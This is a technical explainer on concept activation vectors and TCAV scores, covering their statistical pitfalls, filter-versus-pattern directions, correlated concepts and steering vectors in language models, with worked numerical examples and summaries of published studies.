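In the hidden layer, the direction (1, 1) is a candidate for representing contrast. The two images have activations (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the gradient of the logit with respect to the activation is (4, 5) for both. The logit therefore rises at a rate of 9 along (1, 1), and this one number describes the network's response to contrast in both images. However, no input can move the activation in that direction, because at least one of the two neurons is always off. In a real network, someone must also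 find the direction and check that it represents the intended concept rather than something that tends to occur with it.

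## Sensitivity to a concept

To measure how a network responds to stripes, an analyst needs a direction in a layer's activation space that represents stripes. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) derives this direction from examples. Its method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), works on a trained network without retraining it, and the concept doesn't have to be one of the network's labels.

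### From example pictures to a score

Suppose the question is whether a photo classifier's "zebra" logit responds to stripes. The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures.
2. Run the network on both sets and record the activations at one layer. A convolutional layer with 512 channels of 14 by 14 positions gives a list of 100,352 numbers per picture.
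3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. Its decision boundary is flat.
4. Take the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures, and scale it to length 1. This is the *concept vector* v, also known as a concept activation vector or CAV.
5. For each zebra photograph, compute the directional derivative of the zebra logit along v. If a is the photograph's activation and h is the rest of the network, this *concept sensitivity* is S = ∇h(a) · v.
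6. Report the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. This is the *TCAV score*.

A small step along v raises the zebra logit for almost every zebra photograph if the score is near 1, and for almost none if it is near 0.

The examples can come from any source. For the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search and found "arms" more important than the other concepts they tried. Earlier visualisations of the class had also shown arms holding the dumbbells. The class "apron" responded strongly to the concept "female", although nobody had trained the network to recognise gender. An analyst can also replace the random pictures with pictures of related concepts, such as dots and mesh. The vector then represents what distinguishes stripes from other textures.

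Concept sensitivity uses the same kind of gradient as a saliency map, but takes it with respect to a layer's activation and reduces it to one number. The concept's direction is the same for every photograph, so it makes sense to count or average the results over a class.

Unlike integrated gradients, concept sensitivity has no baseline, and the sum of its values for stripes, dots and redness has no particular meaning. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) points out that concept sensitivity is not an attribution. The zebra logit may therefore be very sensitive to stripes even for a photograph of a white horse.

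### The calculation on the small network

The small network with the flat top outputs F = p − q, which equals x + y up to a ceiling of 2. Let the concept be "bright", with example activations (3, 1) and (2.5, 0.5), and let the random examples have activations (1, 0) and (0.5, 0). A simple substitute for the classifier is the *difference of means*, which subtracts the average random activation from the average concept activation:

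(2.75, 0.75) − (0.75, 0) = (2, 0.75).

Scaled to length 1, this vector is about (0.94, 0.35). The gradient with respect to (p, q) is (1, −1) everywhere, so the concept sensitivity is 0.94 − 0.35 = 0.59 for every input, and the TCAV score is 1. A linear support vector machine (SVM), which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, would give a vector of about (0.95, 0.32), a sensitivity of 0.63 and the same TCAV score.

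The sensitivity is 0.59 even at the input (2, 1), where no small change to x or y affects the output. The concept vector points partly in a direction that inputs can't produce there. Adding the full difference of (2, 0.75) to the activation (3, 1) would raise F to 3.25, but no real input raises F above 2. The derivative correctly describes how the output responds to changes in the layer's activations, but not what happens when a bright input gets brighter.

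The TCAV score also depends on the random examples. Suppose their activations were (2.25, 0.25) and (2, 0) instead. The difference of means would be (0.625, 0.625), the concept sensitivity would be 0, and the TCAV score would drop from 1 to 0, even though the network and the concept examples are the same. This happens because the original vector came from comparing bright inputs with dim ones, and the new one comes from comparing bright inputs with slightly less bright ones, which F does not distinguish. The random set is therefore a hidden reference, like the baseline in an attribution. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) warns that the score may depend strongly on this "rather arbitrary" choice, and describes an attack that aims to push a class's score towards 0 or 1.

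### Pictures with unreliable captions

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks for which they could work out roughly what each one relied on. They printed a caption at the bottom of pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and replaced some of the captions with a random word, such as "rabbit". The noise level was the percentage of captions replaced. They trained four networks, each at a different noise level. Each network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both.

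To find out which, they tested the networks on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network could classify the pictures without them, and if it fell, the network had relied on the captions. They then made concept vectors for each class's images and for its captions, shuffling all the pixels outside the caption in the caption examples.

For cabs, the networks relied more on the picture than on the caption at every noise level, and the TCAV scores were consistent with this. For cucumbers, which of the two they relied on more depended on the noise. The less reliable the captions were during training, the better the network did without them, and the higher the TCAV score for the image concept.

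Kim and colleagues then checked whether people could learn the same thing from saliency maps. They recruited 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They used integrated gradients and SmoothGrad to make the maps, and included only the networks trained at 0% and 100% noise. Each worker judged one network in six tasks, one for each combination of class and type of map. In each task, the worker looked at four images with their maps, rated how important the picture and the caption each were to the model on 10-point scales, and then rated their own confidence.

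Workers identified the more important cue from the maps only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference or favoured the wrong cue. Whenever one type of map led them to the right cue, the other did not. Workers were about as likely to be very confident in a wrong answer as in a right one.

This is strong evidence that untrained people can't reliably tell from such maps which of two cues a network uses. No worker saw a TCAV score, so the result doesn't show that they would do better with TCAV. The maps may still have been correct, since even a correct map of derivatives or contributions can be hard to turn into a judgement about a whole caption.

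The evidence for TCAV itself comes from four networks, and Kim and colleagues describe the match for only two of the three classes. The ground truth is also approximate, because a network that does well without captions might still change its answer when it sees a wrong one. Swapping the captions would have tested this directly. The experiment was unusually easy for a method based on examples, because the picture and the caption were in separate parts of the image and the researchers could make clean examples of each.

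A medical example from outside the laboratory offers some support, though it has no ground truth. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the score was high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and a doctor who saw the results said she would like to tell the network to give the aneurysms less weight.

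### What the significance test can miss

Even a random set of pictures yields a concept vector, and a meaningless vector can still get a high score. Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random pictures each time. A t-test then checks whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. At one layer, the test filtered out high scores for "dotted" in zebras. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) reports that the published code instead compares the concept's scores with those of vectors trained on random pictures alone.

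A significant score differs consistently from 0.5, but the difference can be small. If 500 runs have an average of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the t-test against 0.5 gives a p-value below 0.0001. The runs also share the same concept pictures, so if most of the striped pictures happen to be outdoors, that affects all 500 vectors.

Even a TCAV score of 1 can come from a negligible effect, because the score counts only the signs of the sensitivities. Ten thousand sensitivities of 0.001 give the same score as ten thousand of 10. One reason to count signs is that the units of an activation are arbitrary, but Schrouff and colleagues show that doing so can mislead. They trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. Each bar was red or green, independently of its orientation, and the network classified every test image correctly. The network was less sensitive to colour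 than to orientation, yet the TCAV score for colour was significant at two of the three layers.

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, tested TCAV for false positives on a photo classifier. They paired classes with concepts that seemed unrelated, such as great white sharks with textures and aprons with colours, and every pair was significant under TCAV. Their method, RCAV, moves the activation a fixed distance along the concept vector and measures the change in the class's probability. It also replaces the t-test with a *permutation test*, which shuffles the labels marking which pictures show the concept, trains a vector on the shuffled labels and computes its score. This is repeated many times, and the p-value is the share of shuffled vectors whose scores are at least as far from neutral as the real vector's score.

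To separate the two changes, Pfau and colleagues tried each way of measuring sensitivity with three tests. These are the shares of significant results for textures and sharks, before correction for multiple testing:

| Test | RCAV's finite step | TCAV's derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation test | 13% | 60% |
| Comparison with random directions | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

Most of the improvement comes from the permutation test, since RCAV with a t-test is almost as bad as TCAV. Pfau and colleagues explain that scores from shuffled labels don't follow a normal distribution and vary more than the t-test assumes. The number of tests is small, though. Three textures at five layers would make 15 tests, which fits all the percentages, and 13% would then be just two results. Pfau and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows whether the network ignores texture in sharks, so some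 of the "false" positives could be true.

### Why scores change between runs

Repeating the procedure with new random examples can change the TCAV score, for example from 0.7 to 0.5. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) prove that, with the concept examples held fixed, the variance of the concept vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Experiments on images, text, tables and combined image–text models gave the same result. A concept sensitivity is a dot product with the concept vector, so its variance falls at the same rate.

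The variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling as N grew. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to borderline inputs, whose true concept sensitivity is zero or close to it. If the true sensitivity is exactly zero, the estimate's sign is random for each new concept vector, however precise the estimate is. All the inputs share one concept vector, so the estimates for many borderline inputs can change sign together.

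For inputs whose sensitivity is close to zero but not exactly zero, the variance should eventually fall as N grows. Suppose the sensitivity has a true value of 0.02σ and its estimate is normally distributed with standard error σ/√N. The chance of getting the wrong sign then drops only from 47% to 36% as N goes from 10 to 300, the range in the experiments, but it drops to 2% at N = 10,000. Some of the observed plateaus may therefore be slow declines. In a later experiment on photographs of birds, *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) found that the variance of the score did fall between 40 and 400 examples.

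Averaging the scores of s independent runs divides the variance by s, so Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting a limited supply of random pictures among several runs to get a stable score. To get a stable vector, they recommend using all the pictures at once with the difference of means, which was the most stable estimator for a given computing time.

### Soft votes instead of signs

Schnoor and colleagues object that splitting the examples makes each vector noisier and pulls the average score towards 0.5. Their alternative, α-TCAV, trains one vector on all the examples and replaces each yes-or-no vote with a gradual one:

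vote = Φ(κS/τ).

Here τ is the standard error of the concept sensitivity S, estimated separately for each input, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. A sensitivity of 0.2 standard errors counts as 0.58 when κ = 1, whereas it counts as 1 in the standard TCAV score.

They propose two values for κ. With κ = 1, the vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, assuming both signs were equally likely beforehand. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the average vote matches that of s separate runs.

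The difference is easiest to see for a single input. Suppose its true sensitivity is 2.24 standard errors above zero when one vector uses all the examples. If five vectors use a fifth of the examples each, their standard errors are √5 times as large, so the same sensitivity is only 1 standard error above zero. Schnoor and colleagues' formulas then give:

| Method | Average vote for this input | Variance for an input with zero sensitivity |
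|---|---|---|
| One vector, signs only | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| Five vectors, signs only, averaged | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| α-TCAV, matched to five vectors | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| α-TCAV, κ = 1 | 0.94 | 0.08 |

The matched version has about a third less variance than five separate runs and needs only one vector. The version with κ = 1 is less biased towards 0.5 but more variable. For an input with zero sensitivity, its vote is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, no matter how many examples there are. The variance of this vote is 1/12, a third of the variance of a hard vote, which doesn't fall with more data either.

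Schnoor and colleagues say that α-TCAV takes the magnitude of the sensitivity into account, but it does so only relative to the standard error. As the number of examples grows, τ shrinks, and eventually even a sensitivity of 0.001 gets a vote close to 1. The irrelevant colour in the bar experiment could therefore still get a high score. In the bird experiment, which covered ten attributes and ten species, smoothing hardly changed the ranking of the concepts. α-TCAV makes the score more reproducible, but to show how strongly a class responds, an analyst still has to report the average sensitivity. Multiplying this average by the distance between the two average activations expresses it in units of output, which in the small network gives 0.585 × 2.136 = 1.25.

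### Scores near the output

TCAV scores also differ between layers. *ICON decomposition* (2026) notes that adjacent layers often give inconsistent scores for the same concept, and *GCAV* (2025) proposes a framework to make them more uniform. But some of the variation is real. Kim and colleagues found that stripes influenced the zebra class in earlier layers, while a concept for race had a stronger effect on the "ping-pong ball" class in layers closer to the output. Making the scores more uniform could hide such differences.

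In many image classifiers, the last hidden layer averages each channel over the whole picture, and each logit is then a weighted sum of these averages plus a constant, w · a + b. The gradient is w for every photograph, so the concept sensitivity is always w · v. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, point out that the TCAV score at this layer can therefore only be 0 or 1. (A permutation test on these scores can't find anything there, because every shuffled vector also scores 0 or 1 and so ties with the real one.)

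E-TCAV uses this by computing w · v once, without running the network on any photographs of the class, and taking the result as an estimate for the last few layers. It normally finds v by the difference of means rather than with an SVM, because an SVM's boundary depends on the few examples closest to it and can shift with each random set. On a dataset of celebrity faces, switching from an SVM to the difference of means lowered the standard deviation of the scores in DenseNet-121, an image classifier, from 0.149 to 0.003. With ResNet-50 on a set of artificial shapes, the switch had almost no effect.

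Aslam and colleagues measure the agreement between two layers as 1 minus the average difference between their scores. Agreement with the last hidden layer was mostly above 0.75 for the four layers before it. But on ImageNet, the agreement for ResNet-50 fell to 0.66 two layers back, compared with 0.93 for the SVM, so they recommend the SVM there. In DenseNet-121 on the celebrity faces, agreement was 0.20 for the layer immediately before the last hidden one. The estimate saved between 13% and 32% of the computing time for layers in the last block, which seems a modest gain for the risk of a very different score.

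With the difference of means, the score at the last hidden layer is 1 whenever the network gives the concept pictures a higher average logit for the class than the random pictures. This is because the product of w and the difference between the two average activations equals the difference between these average logits. In the small network the average logits are 2 and 0.75, and their difference is the same 1.25 as before.

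Aslam and colleagues tested the concept "necktie" in networks that detect blonde hair, using pictures of people with and without neckties, and the score for "not blonde" was 1. But more than 99% of blonde people in this dataset wear no necktie, so a network that used only hair would also give the people with neckties a higher average logit for "not blonde" and get the same score.

### Finite steps and integrals along a concept

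RCAV's finite step is meant to capture effects that a derivative misses. Pfau and colleagues tested this on images of lymph-node tissue, after increasing the contrast of the cancerous samples so that a network would learn to use contrast. They then changed each test image's contrast by 3%, recorded how much the prediction changed, and checked how often each method correctly identified which of two images was more sensitive to contrast. At one layer, RCAV was right for 92% of pairs and TCAV for 45%, where chance is 50%. At three other layers, RCAV was right for 83 to 91% and TCAV for 68 to 70%. On pictures of clothes with artificial textures, RCAV was right for 64% and TCAV for 53%.

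Pfau and colleagues blame TCAV's poor result on its linear approximation, but their data suggest other causes as well. The average effect rose tenfold when the step grew from 0.1 to 1, and tenfold again from 1 to 10, as it would if the response were linear. Even with a step of 0.1, RCAV put 81% of the pairs in the right order. They also describe their TCAV measure as a cosine similarity, which ignores the gradient's length, and that length may be what makes one image more sensitive than another. A fairer comparison would have used the derivative of the probability, which keeps the gradient's length.

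A longer step can still lead to activations that no input can produce. In the small network, a step of 10 along the concept vector from (3, 1) raises F from 2 to 7.85.

Schrouff and colleagues combine the concept vector with integrated gradients. Their *integrated conceptual sensitivity* (ICS) chooses a baseline activation a′ and computes

ICS = (a − a′) · v × (average of ∇h · v on the straight line from a′ to a).

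The first factor is how far the activation has moved in the concept's direction, and the second is the average concept sensitivity along the way. For the small network at (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the result is 3.16 × 0.585 = 1.85, and the total output is 2. Completeness doesn't hold, so the result can't be read as a share of the output. For example, the direction (1, 0), which raises only p, gets 3 × 1 = 3, more than the whole output.

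In the network that classified bars by orientation, ICS did not give significant scores to colour. Part of the reason may be that Schrouff and colleagues average the ICS values themselves, while TCAV counts signs. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from integrating.

They also propose baselines designed for concepts, which move the activation backwards along v by some distance λ. ICS then equals the output at a minus the output at a − λv, so an analyst can compute it by running the upper layers twice instead of integrating. One way to choose λ is to move the activation onto the classifier's boundary, where the classifier rates the concept as equally likely to be present or absent. If that boundary lies halfway between the two average activations in the small network, λ is 1.39 for (3, 1), and F falls from 2 to 1.19. But this moves the activation to about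 (1.70, 0.51), which no input can produce.

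## Whether the network uses the concept direction

A concept sensitivity is correct as a derivative along whatever vector the examples produced. To get from "the zebra logit rises along this vector" to "the network relies on stripes", one needs four premises:

- The layer encodes stripes along one line, so adding stripes to any picture moves its activation in about the same direction.
- The classifier's vector points along that line.
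- The vector carries stripes and no other concept.
- Moving an activation along the vector has the effect on the output that stripes are supposed to have.

A classifier can recognise striped pictures perfectly even if none of these is true.

### One line for every input

A layer can make a concept easy to read without encoding it along one line. In the contrast network from the first section, the activation is (h₁, 0) if the first pixel is lighter and (0, h₂) if the second is. In both cases h₁ + h₂ equals the contrast, so a linear classifier can detect high contrast without error. But one more unit of contrast moves (2, 0) to (3, 0) and (0, 2) to (0, 3). The average of these movements is (0.5, 0.5), which matches neither.

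When the logit is 4h₁ + 5h₂, the derivative along the average movement is 4.5, close to the true effects of 4 and 5. If the logit were 4h₁ − 4h₂, the true effects would be 4 and −4, but the derivative would be 0 for both images. An analyst would conclude that the network ignores contrast, although contrast strongly changes the logit in each image.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) measured how well the individual movements agree for 36 behaviours in the language model Llama 2-7B-Chat. Braun gave the model the same question with an answer that showed the behaviour and with one that didn't, and recorded the difference between the two activations. The steering vector was the average of 250 such differences. Steering had a larger effect and backfired on fewer prompts when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. For the least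 steerable behaviours, some differences were at right angles to the vector.

The random choice of questions explains little of this. For most behaviours, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500 pairs. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.) Braun suggests that a single line is often a poor approximation of how the model represents a behaviour. That fits the results, but another possible explanation is that the model represents some of these behaviours only weakly, so unrelated differences between the answers dominate the vectors.

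### Why the classifier's vector can tilt away from the concept

Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first responds to stripes and brightness, and the second only to brightness. Three pictures without stripes have activations (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 4). Adding stripes raises the first neuron's activation by 1, giving (1, 0), (3, 2) and (5, 4). The concept direction is therefore (1, 0).

A classifier that used only the first neuron would mistake a bright picture without stripes for a darker striped one. Subtracting the second neuron's activation from the first's cancels the brightness and leaves 1 for every striped picture and 0 for the others. A linear support vector machine learns this subtraction, and its vector, scaled to length 1, is (0.71, −0.71). This vector separates striped pictures from the others, but it points 45 degrees away from the direction in which stripes move the activation.

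The tilt can make the concept sensitivity wrong in several ways, depending on what the rest of the network computes from the two activation values a₁ and a₂:

| Output | True effect of adding stripes | Derivative along (1, 0) | Derivative along the classifier's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₂ | 0 | 0 | −0.71 |
| a₁ + a₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a₁ + 2a₂ | 1 | 1 | −0.71 |

The classifier's vector suggests an effect where there is none, misses a real one, and reverses the sign of another.

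Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call the classifier's weights a *filter* and the direction in which the concept moves the activation a *pattern*. They estimate the pattern by predicting each activation value from the concept label, the reverse of what a classifier does. When the label is yes or no, this gives the difference of means from the previous section. In the example, the difference is (3, 2) − (2, 2) = (1, 0), because brightness varies equally in both groups and cancels in the averages.

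They also show how far the filter tilts when the two neurons share some noise. Among all weights that separate the two averages equally well, a classifier uses the ones that give the least spread within each group. If the first weight is 1, the second is minus the covariance of the two neurons' noises divided by the variance of the second neuron's noise. If each neuron also had independent noise with the same variance as the brightness, the weights would be (1, −0.5), a tilt of 27 degrees. The filter does not tilt if the noises are uncorrelated.

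A change of units can also reverse the sign of a filter's concept sensitivity, but not that of a pattern's. If one neuron's values become ten times as large and the next layer compensates, the derivative with respect to that neuron falls to a tenth. The neuron's entry in a pattern grows tenfold, as it does in any difference between activations, so its term in the pattern's concept sensitivity stays the same. Pahde and colleagues show that logistic regression without a penalty on large weights shrinks the neuron's weight in the filter to a tenth, so its term in the filter's concept sensitivity falls to a hundredth.

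To test this on real networks, Pahde and colleagues added known concepts to images. They printed timestamps on some photographs of melanoma, a skin cancer, and brightened some X-rays of children's hands. A third dataset contained artificial birds in which one body part, such as the wings, determined the class. They defined the true direction as the change in activation when an image gains the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image classifier, the pattern was closer to this direction than the filter was. However, the filter detected the concept better.

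This comparison somewhat favours the pattern by design, because the difference of means estimates the average change from adding a concept when nothing else differs between the groups. The standard is still reasonable, because an analyst asking how stripes affect the output needs to know about that change.

The bird dataset is a more independent test because a network must use the class-defining part to classify correctly, so the TCAV score for that part should be far from 0.5. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, patterns gave the most extreme score possible and filters gave a less extreme one. In ResNet-18, both did equally well.

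Pahde and colleagues also retrained networks with a penalty on the squared concept sensitivity, which should make a network depend less on the concept if the vector is right. In VGG16, the share of the attribution that fell on the timestamp dropped from 62% to 26% with the pattern, but only to between 54% and 60% with four kinds of filter. In ResNet-18, the share hardly changed with any vector. The pattern did raise that network's accuracy on timestamped images from 54% to 73%, compared with 60% for the best filter, but accuracy on clean images fell from 84% to 76%. The pattern is therefore the better choice for measuring or removing an effect, though removing one can reduce accuracy on clean images.

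### High accuracy without the concept

The classifier's accuracy on its training pictures is almost no evidence that a concept vector is good, although analysts often treat accuracy as such evidence. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained classifiers for 148 concepts in a late layer of ResNet-50, with 50 pictures that contained the concept and 50 that didn't. Every classifier separated its training pictures perfectly. An activation in that layer consists of about 100,000 numbers, and a flat boundary in so many dimensions can almost always split 100 points into any two groups, so randomly shuffled labels would very likely have given the same result.

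Accuracy on new pictures is more informative. It averaged 81%, compared with 50% for guessing. To find out how much of this came from the concept itself, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues collected pictures without horses that the horse classifier had misclassified as containing horses. They trained a second classifier to separate these from other pictures without horses, and did the same for every concept. The second classifiers were trained without any pictures labelled as containing the concept, but still detected it with an average accuracy of 74%. Their vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 with those of the original classifiers. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

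Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary concept vectors rely heavily on things that accompany the concept, such as a field around a horse. However, their choice of pictures biases the test towards this result. The false alarms are by definition pictures that score high along the first vector, so a classifier that separates them from the rest will tend to produce a similar vector. With activations that varied equally in all directions, this would happen even if the first vector represented only horses.

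In the experiment, a classifier reached 74% accuracy without any examples of the concept, so 81% accuracy does not establish that the vector represents the concept. The paper also recommends checking whether the vector responds to the part of a picture that someone has outlined as the concept, and whether the classification stays the same when the picture is altered. Vectors trained to detect the same pattern at every position generally matched their concepts better.

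### Concepts that come along with the label

The difference of means does not solve the problem of correlated concepts. In the two-neuron example, suppose the striped pictures are also brighter by 2 on average. The difference of means is then (3, 2) instead of (1, 0). If the output is a₂, the derivative along this vector is 2, although adding stripes does not change the output.

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) studied how associations between concepts affect their vectors, using artificial pictures of coloured, textured shapes. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" were more similar in a dataset where triangles were the only red shapes than in one where colour and shape were unrelated. When the two concepts occurred only together, their vectors were almost as similar as two vectors for the same concept. The vectors for mutually exclusive colours often pointed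 partly in opposite directions, so the vector for "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green".

This affected the TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on stripes and shape. When colour was unrelated to shape, only those two concepts had high scores across several layers. When triangles were the only red shapes, "red" had a high score too. Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that the network used colour, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained a striped triangle. This shows only that the network didn't need red. Red could still have raised the logit, since every red shape in this dataset was a triangle. Changing the colour of a striped triangle and measuring the logit would show whether it did.

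The meaning of a concept vector also depends on the layer. Nicolson and colleagues call two vectors consistent if adding one to an earlier layer always produces the same change as adding the other to a later layer. They prove that this requires the computation between the layers to be linear, except for a component that repeats exactly with each step along the first vector. Real networks are unlikely to meet this condition. For stripes in ResNet-50, even a vector optimised for consistency was not fully consistent, although ordinary concept vectors were more consistent than random ones.

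A TCAV score doesn't require exact consistency between layers, but the chain rule shows why scores from different layers can still disagree. Moving along v in the earlier layer has the same first-order effect as moving along Jv in the later one, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the later activation with respect to the earlier one. J differs from picture to picture, so a fixed v usually corresponds to many directions in the later layer, and a single vector trained separately there can't match them all.

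In one network, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although the classifiers were more than 93% accurate in both. Nicolson and colleagues measured how common this is with a score that is 1 if the influence has the same sign in all layers and 0 if the layers are split evenly between positive and negative. The score averaged 0.84 on the artificial pictures and 0.87 on ImageNet. It was 0.5 or lower in 23% of cases on the artificial pictures and 14% on ImageNet, meaning the influence in at least a quarter of the layers had the opposite sign to the rest.

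The vector can also encode a concept's position. In a convolutional layer, an analyst can map the vector's length at each position of the grid. When every example had its stripes on the left, the vector was concentrated there. For the class "striped triangles on the left", "stripes on the left" had a high TCAV score, while "stripes on the right" often scored no differently from a random vector, so the network had learned that position matters.

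### A plausible result that failed inspection

Nicolson and colleagues applied these checks to a network that recognises melanoma. Their classifiers for medical concepts were only 50 to 65% accurate when the negative examples were random pictures, so they switched to pictures that doctors had labelled as lacking the concept. This raised accuracy to between 60 and 75%. Many of the TCAV scores agreed across layers, and irregular features had high scores for malignant cases, as a doctor would expect.

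The vector for "regular vascular structures" was more similar to its opposite, "irregular vascular structures", than to any other concept. Its similarity was 0.11 with the opposite and zero or negative with the rest. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared negative examples caused this, and they consider neither set of medical vectors interpretable. A simple explanation is that both vectors partly represented the presence of vascular structures, which distinguished both groups of pictures from those without any. An analyst measuring sensitivity to irregularity would do better to use the regular structures as negative examples.

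They also tested for cues that the network should ignore, such as a ruler in the picture. The ruler classifiers in two layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, but one layer indicated a positive influence and the other a negative one, and these scores don't show which is right.

### Three factors in a language model

A language model makes it possible to test whether a vector has the effect it should, because that effect is known in advance. Adding a vector for "green" ought to make the model more likely to write about green things. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measure this by adding up the probabilities of the words that express the concept. (Strictly, these are tokens, which can be parts of words.)

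A small step v in the activation changes the logits by Jv, where J now holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. The first-order change in the concept's total probability is the covariance, over the whole vocabulary, between two quantities: how much each word's logit rises, and whether the word belongs to the concept (1 if it does, 0 if not). Each word counts in proportion to its probability. For a single word, this is the formula for the derivative of a probability from the second section. Shafran and Geva then use the fact that a covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation:

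change = σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv),

where r is the list of ones and zeros. They name the three factors as follows:

- *Capacity*, σ(Jv), measures how unevenly the step changes the logits. It is 0 if the step raises all of them equally.
- *Responsiveness*, σ(r), equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the concept's present probability. It is largest at P = 0.5 and close to 0 when the concept is almost impossible or almost certain in the current text.
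- *Alignment*, Corr(r, Jv), ranges from −1 to 1 and shows whether the logits of the concept's words rise more than those of other words.

For example, suppose the next word is "green" with probability 0.2, "blue" with probability 0.5 or "red" with probability 0.3, and the concept is "green". Here are two possible steps:

| | Step A | Step B |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the logits of green, blue and red | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 0 |
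| Capacity | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Responsiveness | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Alignment | 0.79 | −0.11 |
| Rate of change of the probability of "green" | 0.22 | −0.04 |

Step B has the higher capacity and raises the logit of "green", but it makes "green" less likely, because it raises "blue" more.

Shafran and Geva studied 50 concepts in four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Another language model wrote texts with and without each concept, and they defined the concept's words as those that occurred only in the texts with it. For each of 16,000 passages from the web, they computed the three factors for every concept, added the concept's difference-of-means vector, and measured the change in the concept's probability. They then compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor.

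Compared with when all three factors were high, the effect was 84% smaller when only capacity was low and 95% smaller when only responsiveness was low. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that the vector made its own concept less likely. When all three factors were low, the effect was close to zero.

For very small steps, these results follow from the formula, because a product is small when one of its factors is small. The experiment shows that larger steps behave similarly and that the factors vary enough in ordinary text to make a large difference. The exact percentages depend on how much each factor varies.

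Few directions had high capacity. Activations in these models have several thousand dimensions, but the output responded mainly to the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, which changed with the text. Differences of means had 90% more capacity than random directions, while the vectors of linear classifiers had only 38% more.

Alignment also depended on the text. For each of several passages, Shafran and Geva computed the direction that best promoted a given concept. In early layers, the best directions for different passages were nearly perpendicular, and in most models their cosine similarity was still below 0.2 in later layers. The best direction for one passage kept at most about 40% of its alignment in another. A fixed concept vector is therefore a compromise between many local directions, and a concept sensitivity measured on one kind of input may not apply to another.

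Finally, they used these findings to build a linear classifier for steering, the *causal probe*, whose vector has to lie within the 128 directions with the highest average capacity. On a measure that combines expression of the concept with fluency, it scored higher than an unrestricted classifier by 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma. It was only slightly less accurate at detecting the concept, at 90.4% compared with 93.8%. But it often steered no better than the plain difference of means, so the gain comes mainly from avoiding the unrestricted classifier's ineffective directions.

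### The best vector for reading is rarely the best for steering

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* by Sadeghi and Becker (2026) looks at what lies between the classifier's vector and the difference of means. They compute

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ, scaled to length 1,

where Δμ is the difference of means, Σ is the covariance of the activations within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a filter that cancels noise, and a large λ gives the difference of means. In the example with stripes and brightness, w turns from (1, −1) towards (1, 0) as λ grows.

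They tested vectors for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. A vector can seem to steer better just because it disrupts the model more, so they scaled the vectors to change the model's predictions for unrelated sentences by the same amount. In all six combinations of model and concept, the vector that steered best was closer to the difference of means than the vector that detected the concept best. When they repeated the test at ten depths, this held in 59 of 60 cases.

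For truthfulness, the best detector had only 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, it steered about as well, and a vector between the two had 27 to 56% more effect than the difference of means. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the vectors came from the same kind of text as the steering test, so the best compromise for steering depends on the concept and the data. The separation between detecting and steering does hold up, as the tilting of filters would suggest.

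Even the difference of means works well for some concepts and poorly for others. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tried to predict how well it works from the examples alone. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared distance between the two averages divided by the total variance within the groups. Across six models and 38 datasets, its correlation with the steering effect was 0.76, so it accounts for a little over half of the variation.

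To find out why, Bhattarai and Alhanai simulated activations with a known concept direction. The ratio closely tracked how well the difference of means recovered that direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This suggests that steering fails when the estimated vector is wrong. But the errors in the simulation seem to come from sampling noise, and Braun found that vectors from real models change little after 150 examples. In real data, a more likely cause of error may be something that always accompanies the concept, and adding examples would not correct that error. As Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge, their results are correlations, so an unmeasured factor could also make activations both easy to separate and easy to steer.

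### Checks on a concept result

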